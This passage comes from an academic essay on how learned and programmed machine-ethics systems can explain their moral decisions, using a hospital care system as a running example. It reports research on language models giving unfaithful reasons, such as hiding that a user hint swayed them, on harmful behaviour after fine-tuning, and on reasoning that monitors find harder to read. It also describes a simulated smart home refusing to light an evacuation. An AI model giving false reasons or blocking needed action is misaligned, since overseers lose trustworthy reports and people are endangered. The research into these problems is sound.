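Neither option harms the patient. Notifying brings the small benefit but, on the Andersons' assumption, violates the patient's autonomy. The program subtracts one option's scores from the other's and compares the differences with minimum values it has learned. Here the differences are 0 for harm, 2 for benefit and −4 for autonomy.

The program learned these values from a slightly different dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The scale allowed 18 cases. The Andersons supplied the verdicts on four of them and reversed the options to produce four examples of wrong choices. The program then found a rule that the health worker should challenge the refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any harm or a severe loss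 of benefit.

The rule also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases. This is a good result, because the four verdicts alone allowed 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways of answering the rest. The scale can represent only these 18 cases for this dilemma, so the rule has been checked on all of them.

However, the scores can leave out something important. The Andersons used the learned rule in EthEl, an eldercare system that reminds patients to take medication and decides when to notify an overseer. A doctor enters how much harm or lost benefit a missed dose could cause and how many hours that would take to happen. The system adjusts the scores as time passes and notifies the overseer once the rule favours doing so.

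To reuse the rule, the Andersons treated notifying the overseer as equivalent to trying again to persuade the patient. But a patient might accept a second conversation and still object to a report to someone else, and none of the three scores specifically covers confidentiality. The Andersons' method allows them to add duties, but someone must first notice that one is missing. A critic therefore needs to know the analogy between the two dilemmas as well as the rule.

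### The objection to the scores

Hooker and Kim object to how the Andersons assign a numerical value to autonomy. They imagine a company that could raise its share price by testifying falsely against a manager and sending her to prison. If the total benefit to stockholders is 10,000, the violation of her autonomy has to score −10,001 to rule this out. If a single stockholder gains 1, a score of −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

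This is a strong objection to any system that adds up benefits and subtracts violations. The learned rule doesn't work that way, because it doesn't allow a challenge to a fully autonomous refusal, however great the benefit. But a weighted sum could have given the same verdict on the refused dose. If benefit has weight *b* and autonomy has weight *a*, notifying scores 2b − 4a, which is negative whenever *a* is more than half of *b*. The scores and the verdict alone therefore don't show which kind of system was used.

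Hooker and Kim also question the ethicists' authority. They looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for an argument that notifying violates autonomy and found only the authors' opinion. If notifying doesn't violate autonomy, both autonomy scores become 0, leaving only the patient's comfort, which favours notifying.

More generally, they argue that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions and that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence about professionals is indirect because, as they acknowledge, the review they cite mainly compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. Still, the makers of a system trained on experts' verdicts should disclose any arguments the experts gave, along with the experts' names.

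### Readable rules can still surprise people

In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) taught a program ethical rules for a customer service chatbot one example at a time. The table shows how the program's rule changed.

| Example answer | Trainer's verdict | Rule after the example |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
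| Has supporting evidence | Acceptable | An answer is unethical if it lacks evidence |
| Exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | Unchanged |
| Exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | Acceptable | An answer is unethical if it lacks evidence or spreads a false belief |
| Does neither | Acceptable | Unchanged |

The first rule fits its only example, but it would forbid the chatbot to answer anyone. The last rule is much more sensible, but the examples don't show whether it is right. Every example that involves spreading a false belief also involves exploiting emotions, so they fit equally well with a rule that forbids the chatbot to spread false beliefs only when it also exploits emotions. A sixth example had both features too, so it couldn't settle the question.

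Because the rule is readable, a customer could also find a mistake in the training by reading two lines. Dyoub and colleagues say that it is unethical to manipulate customers by provoking fear or anger. Yet in the fourth example, an answer that exploits emotions is labeled acceptable, and the resulting rule allows such answers.

Programmed rules can have unexpected results too. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a simulated smart home that used a version of HERA's principle of double effect. It was dark, the house was on fire, and people could leave only if the lights were on. The designers had given people's safety a value of 10 and the lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. The principle rules out any bad means, however minor, so the system refused to turn on the lights for an evacuation.

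The designers hadn't foreseen this, even though they had written every line. Dennis and Fisher argue that even when the people affected have approved a system's values, its makers should check specific scenarios, such as whether it always evacuates in a fire. The same checks work on learned rules if the rules are explicit. If they aren't, makers may have to rely on testing or on probabilistic results that depend on strong assumptions.

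The smart home case does suggest one advantage of explicit ethics. After the system failed, its designers could trace the refusal to the value of −1 and the clause about means. They knew what they disagreed about, even though they still couldn't agree on how to fix it.

### When the reward is known but the policy isn't

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. The reward measures only how satisfactory the action was. As Chaput and colleagues explain, nobody tells the system which action is correct. It uses the rewards to learn a policy, a way of choosing actions in different situations.

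A hospital could publish the reward in full without anyone knowing which policy the system had learned. In the example where half the patients had a 2% risk of relapse and half had a 10% risk, reporting only the high-risk patients gained 2 units per refusal. Suppose that during training every high-risk patient was on the east ward and every low-risk patient was on the west ward. A policy of reporting every refusal on the east ward would earn the same 2 units. If the two groups later swapped wards, the risk-based policy would still gain 2 units per refusal, but the ward-based policy would lose 1.2 because it would report only low-risk patients.

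A consequentialist therefore needs evidence about the policy even if she accepts every number in the reward. The hospital could get some of that evidence by varying the ward and the risk separately in simulated cases.

A deontologist can learn from the reward whether other benefits can outweigh consent. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 50 for reporting a patient who hasn't consented. With relapse and distress scored as before, a report gains 80p − 4 before the penalty, where p is the risk of relapse. The system would therefore get a higher reward by reporting without consent whenever the risk was above 67.5%, though a duty to respect consent would forbid these reports. She can't tell from the reward whether the system learned to make this trade or never encountered a patient at such high risk.

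### Decision trees or neural networks

Designers can make a learned system's decisions easier to explain by choosing a learning method that produces a more readable system. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage system doesn't receive applicants' race but approves fewer and fewer black applicants. If the system is a complicated neural network, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who once lived in poor areas.

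Bostrom and Yudkowsky also want people to be able to predict how a system will treat them. They compare this with the legal practice of following precedent, which helps people plan their lives even if it sometimes preserves a worse rule. They say that decision trees are more transparent to programmers than neural networks, and that transparency is one of several properties society needs. Their view is often summarised more strongly, as an argument for decision trees over neural networks.

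In *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity*, Christopher Santos-Lang favours a mixture of machines that follow fixed rules, machines that keep whichever strategy has worked best, machines that generate random alternatives, and machines that respond mainly to their closest neighbours. He argues that groups solve problems best when their members evaluate things in different ways, and that software should be capable of lasting disagreement. Elsewhere he defends genetic algorithms (which evolve solutions by random variation and selection) and neural networks, because he thinks a society's norms must be free to change.

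His evidence is mostly a personality quiz and a comparison of religious texts, so it gives little guidance about care systems. But his point about change is fair. A tree trained on today's decisions will repeat the mistakes in them, and its readability helps only if somebody revises it.

The case for a readable method seems stronger for the decision to report a patient. A hospital can preserve disagreement by having a second system or a nurse review reports, and can still give the patient a rule to contest. But a tree with thousands of branches would lose much of this advantage, and decision trees cannot do some tasks, such as holding a conversation.

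### If moral skill follows no principle

The discussion so far assumes there is a principle to find, but moral particularists doubt that good moral judgment depends on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* traces the view to Aristotle, who said that moral generalisations hold only for the most part and that judging particular cases depends on perception. The contemporary particularist Jonathan Dancy thinks moral questions have right answers but people don't need principles to find them. He suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules.

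Defenders of principles can reply that particularists have refuted only crude ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains that if killing an aggressor in self-defence is permissible, these defenders might say the true principle is that killing is wrong except in self-defence. But if the list of exceptions is endless, nobody could write it down or use it in an explanation.

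A particularist's machine could explain a decision by comparing it with other cases. Bruce McLaren's program Truth-Teller does this for pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. It lists the reasons that apply to both cases, those that are stronger in one, and those that apply to only one. A care system could explain that it reported a patient because her case resembled an earlier one in which the patient had consented and faced a similar risk. She could answer that the earlier patient had refused out of forgetfulness, whereas she refused because the last dose had made her sick.

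In 2013, the philosopher Marcello Guarini used a small neural network to test what might make cases similar in this way. He trained it on 59 short descriptions of killing or allowing someone to die, each with a motive or consequence, and tested it on 267 more. Guarini never specified which cases were alike, but the network's internal states grouped them anyway.

One kind of case came from debates about abortion. In Thomson's example, you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, but killing for that purpose as impermissible. He measured the distances between cases inside the network and found that one of the killing cases was closer to the permissible cases, although the network still classified it as impermissible.

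Guarini explains this by proposing that killing counts against an act and escape from a burden counts in its favour at both stages, but that their weights change. The escape outweighs the killing in the internal grouping, but the killing outweighs the escape in the final verdict. He calls such considerations contributory standards, meaning that each always counts the same way, for or against an act, but its weight can vary from case to case. If he is right, the network is less particularist than Dancy hoped, because its verdicts depend on separate considerations that can be named in an explanation.

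The experiment is suggestive, but it involves one small network with labels that Guarini chose, and he concedes that another measure of distance might group the cases differently. The interesting result for explanation is that the network's final verdict did not show the conflict inside it. If a case is judged impermissible but is internally close to permissible, a deontologist might treat that as a reason to ask for a second opinion. Guarini has also argued elsewhere that machines need explicit principles to revise what they learned from cases.

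Explaining an act by a principle can also misrepresent a good motive, as with the hospital visit to a friend. Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, complains that modern ethical theories separate what is valuable from what motivates people. A particularist might conclude that the best explanation of the visit mentions only the friend and the illness. But a principle may still apply, since the visitor could have acted out of affection and still done what a sound principle requires.

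### Minimum levels of interpretability

Vijayaraghavan and Badea try to specify how much people must understand about a machine before they use it for moral decisions. They rank four levels by how hard they are to build: a black box, a black box with explanations added afterwards, "algorithmic transparency", and "decomposability". Algorithmic transparency means a formal understanding of how the machine learns, which in practice they treat as rules or probabilistic limits on its behaviour. Decomposability means an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision. The table gives the minimum level they set for several kinds of machine.

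| Kind of machine | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Black box | Explanations or sequences of decisions that are consistent across important groups of people |
| Machine with one purpose | Guarantees about its behaviour |
| General-purpose machine | These guarantees, plus explanations of its steps as it works |
| Many machines acting together | Limits on each machine that combine into limits on the group |
| Machine with several kinds of users | Explanations suited to each, in formal terms and in ordinary language |

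They present these as general safety rules based on limited evidence. The rules leave some gaps when applied to the care system. Suppose the system reacts to patients' tone of voice but always gives their comfort as its reason. Its explanations would be consistent across every group, so it could meet the minimum for a black box even though every explanation was false.

The minimum for machines with one purpose is more useful. Suppose the hospital tests the system on 3,000 invented patients who haven't consented, and the system reports none of them. The hospital can then be about 95% confident that the system would report fewer than one in 1,000 such patients. A deontologist should welcome this limit, but it applies only to patients like those in the test. If all 3,000 were on the west ward, the test would not expose the system that had learned to report refusals on the east ward. The test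 also gives a consequentialist no information about relapses.

Vijayaraghavan and Badea advise against machines that learn their ethics without any moral framework, because such machines are more likely to have learned improper principles, which matter in new environments. They prefer programmed or hybrid systems. The underdetermination argument supports this advice, and a hybrid care system could easily follow it. A learned component would estimate the risk of relapse, and a separate programmed check would block any report about a patient who hadn't consented. A deontologist could read the check without understanding the rest of the system.

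However, a hybrid system is safer in this way only if the framework restricts its decisions as it makes them. If designers use a principle only to choose training examples, the system may still learn something other than that principle. Vijayaraghavan and Badea also accept that people can trust some black boxes in narrow, well-defined tasks, so the advice is best read as a warning about unfamiliar cases.

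### Published principles for language models

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a published constitution, and OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT using a published Model Spec. Each document describes how the company wants its models to behave. By Vijayaraghavan and Badea's definitions, such models are probably hybrids, since their training combines written principles with learning from examples.

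The documents help critics, who can object to a principle before it affects them and, if a model behaves differently from the text, ask whether the company regards this as a fault. But the text states only what the company was aiming for. In HERA, the published formula can be the one the program evaluates. A language model's behaviour depends on the numerical parameters that training produced, so publishing the principles doesn't reveal how the model will respond to a new case. A model may also be able to quote a principle accurately without following it, and whether its stated reasons are its real ones is a separate problem.

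Even a model that followed the text would have to interpret it. Vijayaraghavan and Badea's Interpretation Problem is that any symbols given to a machine have endless possible interpretations. Even a short principle such as "respect patients' autonomy" can be read in different ways, as the Andersons' dispute with Hooker and Kim shows. Two companies could train models on that sentence that treat the same patient differently, and each could say that its model had learned the principle correctly.

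Companies should therefore publish evidence of how the model behaves alongside the principles. They could describe how they used the principles in training, who judged the model's answers, and how often the model departed from each principle in tests. The most informative tests would use cases where competing interpretations of the principles give different answers.

Later training can make this evidence out of date. In 2025, researchers reported that language models fine-tuned on insecure computer code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. When a user mentioned being bored, one model suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired medications. The fine-tuning data contained no such advice. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its own records therefore can't rely on the developer's principles and test results alone.

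Some retraining is desirable because moral standards change. Chaput and colleagues designed two learning algorithms to adapt when the reward changes, and tested them in a simulated neighbourhood that shares energy. But the more readily a system adapts, the sooner an explanation of how it makes decisions may become outdated.

Overall scores can hide such changes. Suppose two versions of a care system each agree with a panel of ethicists on 970 of 1,000 test cases. If the 30 cases that one version gets wrong are all different from the 30 that the other gets wrong, the versions disagree with each other on 60. After retraining, the makers should publish the cases in which the verdict changed. A patient who complains should get an explanation of the version that made the decision about her.

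### What each critic needs

The table combines these demands with the ones for programmed systems. It assumes that the deontologist thinks reasons can affect permissibility. A deontologist who agrees with Scanlon would usually need less information about motives.

| Standard of judgment | Programmed ethics | Learned ethics |
|---|---|---|
| **Consequentialist** | The options, forecasts, probabilities and value function, whose interests counted, and the margin between options. If the system follows a rule, its effects compared with those of alternative rules. | The same information where the system uses it, and otherwise independent estimates of its effects. Also the source of the examples or rewards, results for different groups, tests that separate real causes of good outcomes from accidental patterns, and new results after retraining. |
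| **Deontological** | The rule, its exceptions and its priority over other duties, the facts about consent and promises, and the reasons of the people who wrote and installed it. | The same facts about consent and promises, and the reasons of the people who trained and installed the system. Also whose verdicts it learned from and their grounds, evidence of which considerations affect its decisions, any duties that a separate check enforces, and new tests of all this after retraining. |

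## Are a learned system's stated reasons its real ones?

A hospital that doesn't know what its care system learned might ask it. If the system runs on a language model, it can produce fluent reasons for any decision. It may write them before the decision, in reasoning text called a chain of thought, or afterwards, when somebody asks for an explanation. In either case, the stated reasons may not match what produced the decision.

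Suppose the system reports a patient who has consented to being reported. It explains that it did so because the dose he refused would have eased his discomfort, but it actually reported him because he refused angrily. A false reason like this can reverse a deontologist's verdict, as it did with the ambulance driver, unless she agrees with Scanlon that reasons seldom affect permissibility.

The explanation misleads a consequentialist only if it hides the forecast, the values or what the system will do next. In this case, she would expect reports about patients the dose would help but get reports about angry patients. If the two groups always contained the same people, believing the false reason would do her no harm.

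### Reasons before and after the decision

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared the moral reasons that language models give before deciding with those they give afterwards. They used 640 short trolley problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes is about to kill one of two groups, and the model must choose which to save. The groups have one to five members and vary in gender, age, social status and fitness, so a model might have to choose between one girl and five elderly women.

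One version of the prompt has the model reason step by step before deciding, and the other has it decide first. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each piece of reasoning with one or more of 16 rationales. Eight count as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the people with the longest to live, and eight count as deontological, such as treating everyone as equals or following the law. The score is the share of consequentialist rationales minus the share of deontological ones, so it runs from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist).

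| Average across models | Reasoned first | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Score, all dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Score, age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Score, gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Score, social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Score, fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Share of savable lives saved | 0.792 | 0.641 |

The last row covers only dilemmas with groups of unequal size. It would be 1 if the models always saved the larger group and 0 if they always saved the smaller one.

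Samway and colleagues write in their abstract that chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles. But the score of 0.052 is almost balanced, with about 53% of the rationales consequentialist and 47% deontological. It is above zero only because of the age dilemmas, as the other three categories average about −0.05. They also tested six models trained to reason at length before answering, and four of them scored above zero. The difference between the two orders is better supported, since the reasons were more consequentialist in every category when the models decided before giving reasons.

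The experiment can't establish that models decide on one ground and then explain themselves on another, because it never collected two accounts of the same decision. The two conditions used different prompts and led to different choices, as the last row of the table shows. The prompts also used different labels for the reasoning. When the prompt asked for a "Decision" followed by a "Scratchpad", most models still filled in the scratchpad first, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in that condition. A more direct test would record a model's reasoning and decision, ask it later to explain the same decision, and compare the two texts.

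The labels are also uncertain. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels, was 0.820 out of 1 on a sample that people had also labelled. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to choose between five men and five homeless people. Its reasoning ends by slightly favouring the group of higher social standing, but it then chooses the homeless people. The classifier, which saw only the reasoning, labelled it as choosing at random and helping the underprivileged. Both labels count as deontological, but neither describes the reasoning's final consideration.

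Some of the categories are debatable as well. Treating everyone as equals counts as deontological, but a classic utilitarian also gives everyone's interests equal weight. If she considers only the number of lives saved, she has no preference between two groups of the same size. This may partly explain why every model looked more deontological when the groups were the same size. It may also explain why models that appealed to equality more often tended to save more lives.

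Samway and colleagues found that, across models, rationales given before a decision correlated more strongly with how many lives the model saved than rationales given afterwards did. They suggest that reasoning written first is more faithful, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality. The correlation compares whole models, so a patient couldn't use it to determine whether the reason given for one report was the real one.

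### High marks for moral reasoning

Other researchers assess how well models reason about moral questions. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, from whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked to whether an AI system should bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for marking a model's reasoning, such as whether it identifies the people affected, and another model applies them.

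On average, the reasoning of 14 models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about logically weighing considerations against each other. In a separate set of 150 dilemmas, the models had to reason within a particular moral theory. They averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology and 64.8% on act utilitarianism, but 56.7% on contractarianism, which bases morality on a bargain between self-interested people.

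These marks measure the quality of the text. A model that can write good Kantian reasons on request can also write them for a decision it reached in some other way, so a high mark could make a false explanation harder to spot. *MoReBench* compares the marks for models' reasoning with the marks for their final responses, and takes a correlation of 0.472 as a sign that the reasoning is moderately faithful. But the correlation shows at most that models which write better reasoning also tend to write better responses. For many commercial models, the "reasoning" was a generated summary, so readers wouldn't have seen the original.

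Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found that models commonly use impressive moral language whatever the dilemma. They classified more than 600 responses from 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles. About 86% of the responses fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of human adults. The average stage was nearly the same for a dilemma about a runaway trolley as for one about a stolen loaf.

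In most models, the stated reasoning broadly matched the chosen action. In a few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, high-minded justifications often accompanied choices that Kasat and colleagues assigned to a lower Kohlberg stage. They call the general pattern "moral ventriloquism". The mismatch is suggestive, but assigning a stage to a choice alone is questionable, because Kohlberg's stages describe the reasons people give, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices.

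A single chain of thought can also appeal to several theories. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason in four steps, and another model divided 100 points among five moral theories at each step. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of the transitions between consecutive steps, and fewer than a fifth of the chains kept the same one throughout. Some of this switching is probably minor, because the leading theory averaged only 24 to 29 points, and an even split would give each theory 20. A small change of emphasis could therefore put another theory in the lead.

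Still, a consequentialist and a deontologist could each find a sentence they like in the same text, and neither could tell which sentence affected the model's judgment. Telling the model to use only one theory doesn't seem to be a good solution, since in a related experiment with six models it lowered the accuracy of their moral judgments from 60.8% to 53.4%.

### Changing one factor at a time

Researchers can test whether a stated reason is the real one by changing a factor and seeing whether the decision and the explanation change with it. Suppose the hospital writes 100 cases in which a patient refuses a dose, and makes four versions of each by varying whether the refusal is angry or polite and whether the dose would ease the patient's discomfort. Everything else stays the same, and every patient has consented to reports. The table gives invented results.

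| Refusal | Would the dose ease discomfort? | Patients reported | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Yes | 80 of 100 | Comfort |
| Angry | No | 78 of 100 | Safety |
| Polite | Yes | 22 of 100 | Comfort |
| Polite | No | 20 of 100 | Safety |

Anger raises the number of reports by 58 but never appears in the explanations. If the system treated comfort as a sufficient reason, it would report everyone in the third row, but comfort adds only two reports, even though it changes the explanation. A deontologist should therefore reject the explanation. A consequentialist would want to know whether angry patients benefit more from reports than polite ones do, because the system acts as if they do.

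Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked three small models multiple-choice questions about subjects such as science and algebra, each with and without a hint, for example that an expert favours answer B. If a model gives B only when it sees the hint, the hint influenced it, but if it gives B either way, the hint may have made no difference. The models often switched to the hinted answer and then justified it as though they had reached it independently. Someone reading only the justification may be unable to tell whether the model switched or would have chosen B anyway, so the test needs both prompts.

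The method also works for moral dilemmas. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built a generator that varies one feature of a dilemma at a time, such as how many people an action would save for each person it sacrifices. When Llama 3.2 90B read the dilemmas as text, its probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when acting would save one person and sacrifice ten to 0.6 when it would save ten and sacrifice one. When the model saw the dilemmas as images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of the numbers. Yang and colleagues tested only the model's choices, but if it had cited the number of lives at stake to explain a choice about an image, these results would be good grounds for doubting that explanation.

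Such tests can miss a factor, such as anger, if nobody suspects that it matters. They can also miss a factor when a decision is overdetermined. If the system reports anyone who is either angry or at high risk of relapse, removing the anger from a high-risk case doesn't change the decision, so the hospital would have to vary both factors together.

The opposite mistake is to reject an explanation as false when it is only incomplete. If anger is sometimes a symptom of confusion, and the system cites confusion, the anger may have influenced the decision as evidence of confusion. The hospital could check this by including patients who are angry for an obvious and unrelated reason, such as a cold dinner.

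### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also leave the case alone and alter the chain of thought. *LIFT* (2025) measures how much a step of reasoning matters by replacing it and calculating how far the probability of the original answer falls:

faithfulness(rᵢ) = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the answer, *r* is the original reasoning and *r*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same reasoning with step *i* changed. Suppose the care system is 80% likely to report an angry patient after writing that the dose would ease his discomfort. The hospital changes this sentence to say the dose would make no difference. If the probability falls to 79%, the score is about 0.01, so the sentence had almost no effect on the answer. If it falls to 20%, the score is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms), so the system was relying on the sentence.

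*MoReBench* includes a moral version of this test. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote reasoning supporting each of two possible actions. The researchers then replaced three models' own reasoning with the experts'. The models changed their choice in fewer than 10% of cases when the new reasoning supported their original choice, and in 80.7% to 92.3% of cases, depending on the model, when it supported the other action.

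This is good evidence that the text before a decision can affect it. But text can affect a decision without giving the real reasons for it, so *MoReBench* goes too far in concluding that chains of thought are probably faithful in this setting. For example, a patient's anger might lead the care system to write an alarming account of his condition, which then leads it to report him. Editing the account would change the decision, so the system would pass the test, even though the account never mentions the anger.

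The result raises another worry. If a model usually follows whatever argument appears in its chain of thought, anyone who can insert text there can choose the verdict, and the record will show a plausible reason for it.

### Looking inside the network

A third kind of test examines the network's internal activity. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to predict something, such as the model's coming decision, from the numbers inside the network. If a probe can predict the decision before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning it then writes may be a rationalisation.

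In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to use a software tool. A simple probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the first word of reasoning. They then altered the network's activity to push it towards the opposite decision, which reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the task. The reasoning often justified the new decision.

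Mirtaheri and Belkin found something similar with their hints. Before the model wrote anything, a probe could predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer about as well as another model could after reading all of the first model's reasoning. At the end of the reasoning, the probe predicted the switch better than the other model did.

However, some decisions seem to form during the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes on a model that decides whether to intervene. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could predict its decision almost perfectly from the prompt (0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the model reasoned first, the decision became readable only near the end, where the probe reached 0.976. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that, in a puzzle with several candidate answers, a probe predicted the final answer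 from the prompt no better than chance. The paper also distinguishes a signal for the final answer from a signal for the candidate that the model is about to name. If a probe picks up the second signal, it could be mistaken for evidence of an early decision.

Whether a model decides before it reasons appears to depend on the model and the task. None of these experiments involved moral dilemmas, and the timing of a decision wouldn't establish whether the stated reasons are the real ones. A care system could decide at the last moment and still omit the patient's anger from its explanation, or it could decide immediately on the basis of consent and then correctly cite consent.

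Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, also looked for moral concepts in 14 models, using a theory from moral psychology that divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each concern corresponded to a distinct direction in the network, meaning a pattern of internal activity. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire shifted accordingly in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern.

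This is better evidence than a probe alone can give, because the researchers changed something and observed the effect. Huang and colleagues point out that a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. They found signs of particular moral theories in certain layers of two models, but their probes had learned from labels describing the models' written reasoning. The probes may therefore have detected which theory the text would sound like, which may not be what decided the case.

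Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used a similar method on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The pattern for a dilemma partly combined the patterns for the two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the moral tension rather than a judgment already reached. That may be right, but the probes were trained only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, not to detect a judgment. The models were also small and had not been trained to answer questions.

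Consequentialists and deontologists can both value things like care and fairness, which are concerns rather than moral theories. A more useful experiment on the care system would look for a pattern in its network that represents consent. If suppressing that pattern made the system start reporting patients who had never consented, researchers would have evidence that consent had been restraining it. They could test the estimated risk of relapse the same way. A deontologist could learn from these experiments which considerations the system was using, even where two possible rules would have produced the same reports. She still couldn't learn why the hospital wanted the reports, because that reason was never in the network.

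### Training models to give their real reasons

If models leave out what influenced them, developers could train them to include it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes training that makes it easier to predict from a model's reasoning how it would answer a changed question. In one example, a model answered "no" because the user had suggested it, but didn't mention the suggestion in its reasoning. After the training, the model first reasoned in favor of "yes", then stated that it was deferring to the user's opinion and answered "no". A reader could then correctly predict that the model would have answered "yes" without the suggestion.

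A consequentialist most needs this kind of faithfulness, because it lets her predict how the system will behave in other cases. A deontologist also benefits, even when the reason is bad. If the care system's explanation was that it reported a patient for being rude, both would know what to object to.

Training can also make models' reasoning less faithful. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) mentions an earlier finding that some reinforcement-style training does this while accuracy stays the same. A hospital that checked only accuracy wouldn't notice. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how advanced models reach their decisions.

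### People rationalise too

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach moral judgments through quick intuitions and then look for reasons, mostly to persuade others. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret and using contraception, and neither is harmed. Many people say this is wrong, citing the risk of birth defects or emotional damage. When reminded that the story rules these out, they often keep their verdict but admit they can't explain it, so it can't have depended on the reasons they gave.

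Critics reply that people may not believe such an act would be harmless, in which case the reasons they gave were their real ones. Haidt also thought reasoning had a role, because although people seldom argue themselves out of an intuition, other people's arguments can change it.

If Haidt is even partly right, we may be holding machines to a double standard. A nurse who reports an angry patient may sincerely believe she did it for his comfort, even if she had another motive. Kant thought people can never be certain of their own motives, so deontologists have always had to judge acts without fully knowing the reasons behind them. It would be unreasonable to reject a care system just because nobody can prove its explanations are complete.

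But people's unreliability is a reason to trust stated reasons less, whether they come from a nurse or a care system. It doesn't justify accepting a reason that a test has shown to be false. Tests with invented patients are far easier to run on the system than on a nurse, so the hospital can reasonably ask for more evidence about the system.

People also have an advantage over language models, because giving a reason can change how they act later. A nurse who gives comfort as her reason has committed herself to it in front of her colleagues. If they later ask why she didn't report a polite patient who was in just as much discomfort, she may be embarrassed into treating the two alike, so that her rationalisation gradually becomes her real reason. A language model's explanation to one patient may have no effect on how it treats the next. If the hospital wants the system to act consistently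 on its stated reasons, it has to build something to enforce this, such as a check that flags cases where the same reason applied to two patients but the system treated them differently.

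## What people gain from a machine's moral explanation

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if somebody can do something with it. A nurse who reads why the care system reported a patient might get better at predicting its next report or noticing when it is wrong, or she might just feel reassured. Researchers have run many experiments on moral advice from machines, mostly using trolley problems, but they measured different effects, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

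### Four measures

When understanding is used to measure an explanation's success, it means being able to predict what the system will decide in other cases. Trust means being willing to rely on the system. Agreement means believing that a particular decision was right. People can object if they can notice that a decision is wrong and say why.

| Measure | How the hospital could test it |
|---|---|
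| Understanding | Explain one decision to nurses and ask them to predict another |
| Trust | Ask them how far they would rely on the system for the next patient |
| Agreement | Ask them whether a report was right, before and after they read the explanation |
| Ability to object | Include some mistaken reports and ask them to find the mistakes |

Suppose the system reports a patient and cites a consent form that belongs to someone else with the same surname. A nurse who reads the explanation may understand the rule, agree with the report, trust the system more and still miss the mistake. A colleague who distrusts all software may reject the report without knowing what is wrong with it. Only a nurse who checks the form can point out that it belongs to someone else.

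Some details in an explanation can raise both understanding and trust, while others raise mainly understanding. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) asked 100 people to rate seven kinds of explanation for a robot's route. When an explanation added that a move led to the shortest route, people reported better understanding and more trust. When it added that the move kept the most future routes open, they reported better understanding but hardly any more trust. Explaining only the critical moves lowered both ratings. The study involved no moral decisions, and people who say they understand a robot may still be unable to predict what it will do.

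### Predicting the next verdict

Krarup and colleagues asked people to make predictions, to test whether the kind of explanation their program generates helps people understand a robot's moral principles. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, leaving out anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Each participant read the lever case and a robot's judgment of it, with a reason based on one of three principles.

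| Principle | Robot's verdict on pulling the lever | Reason |
|---|---|---|
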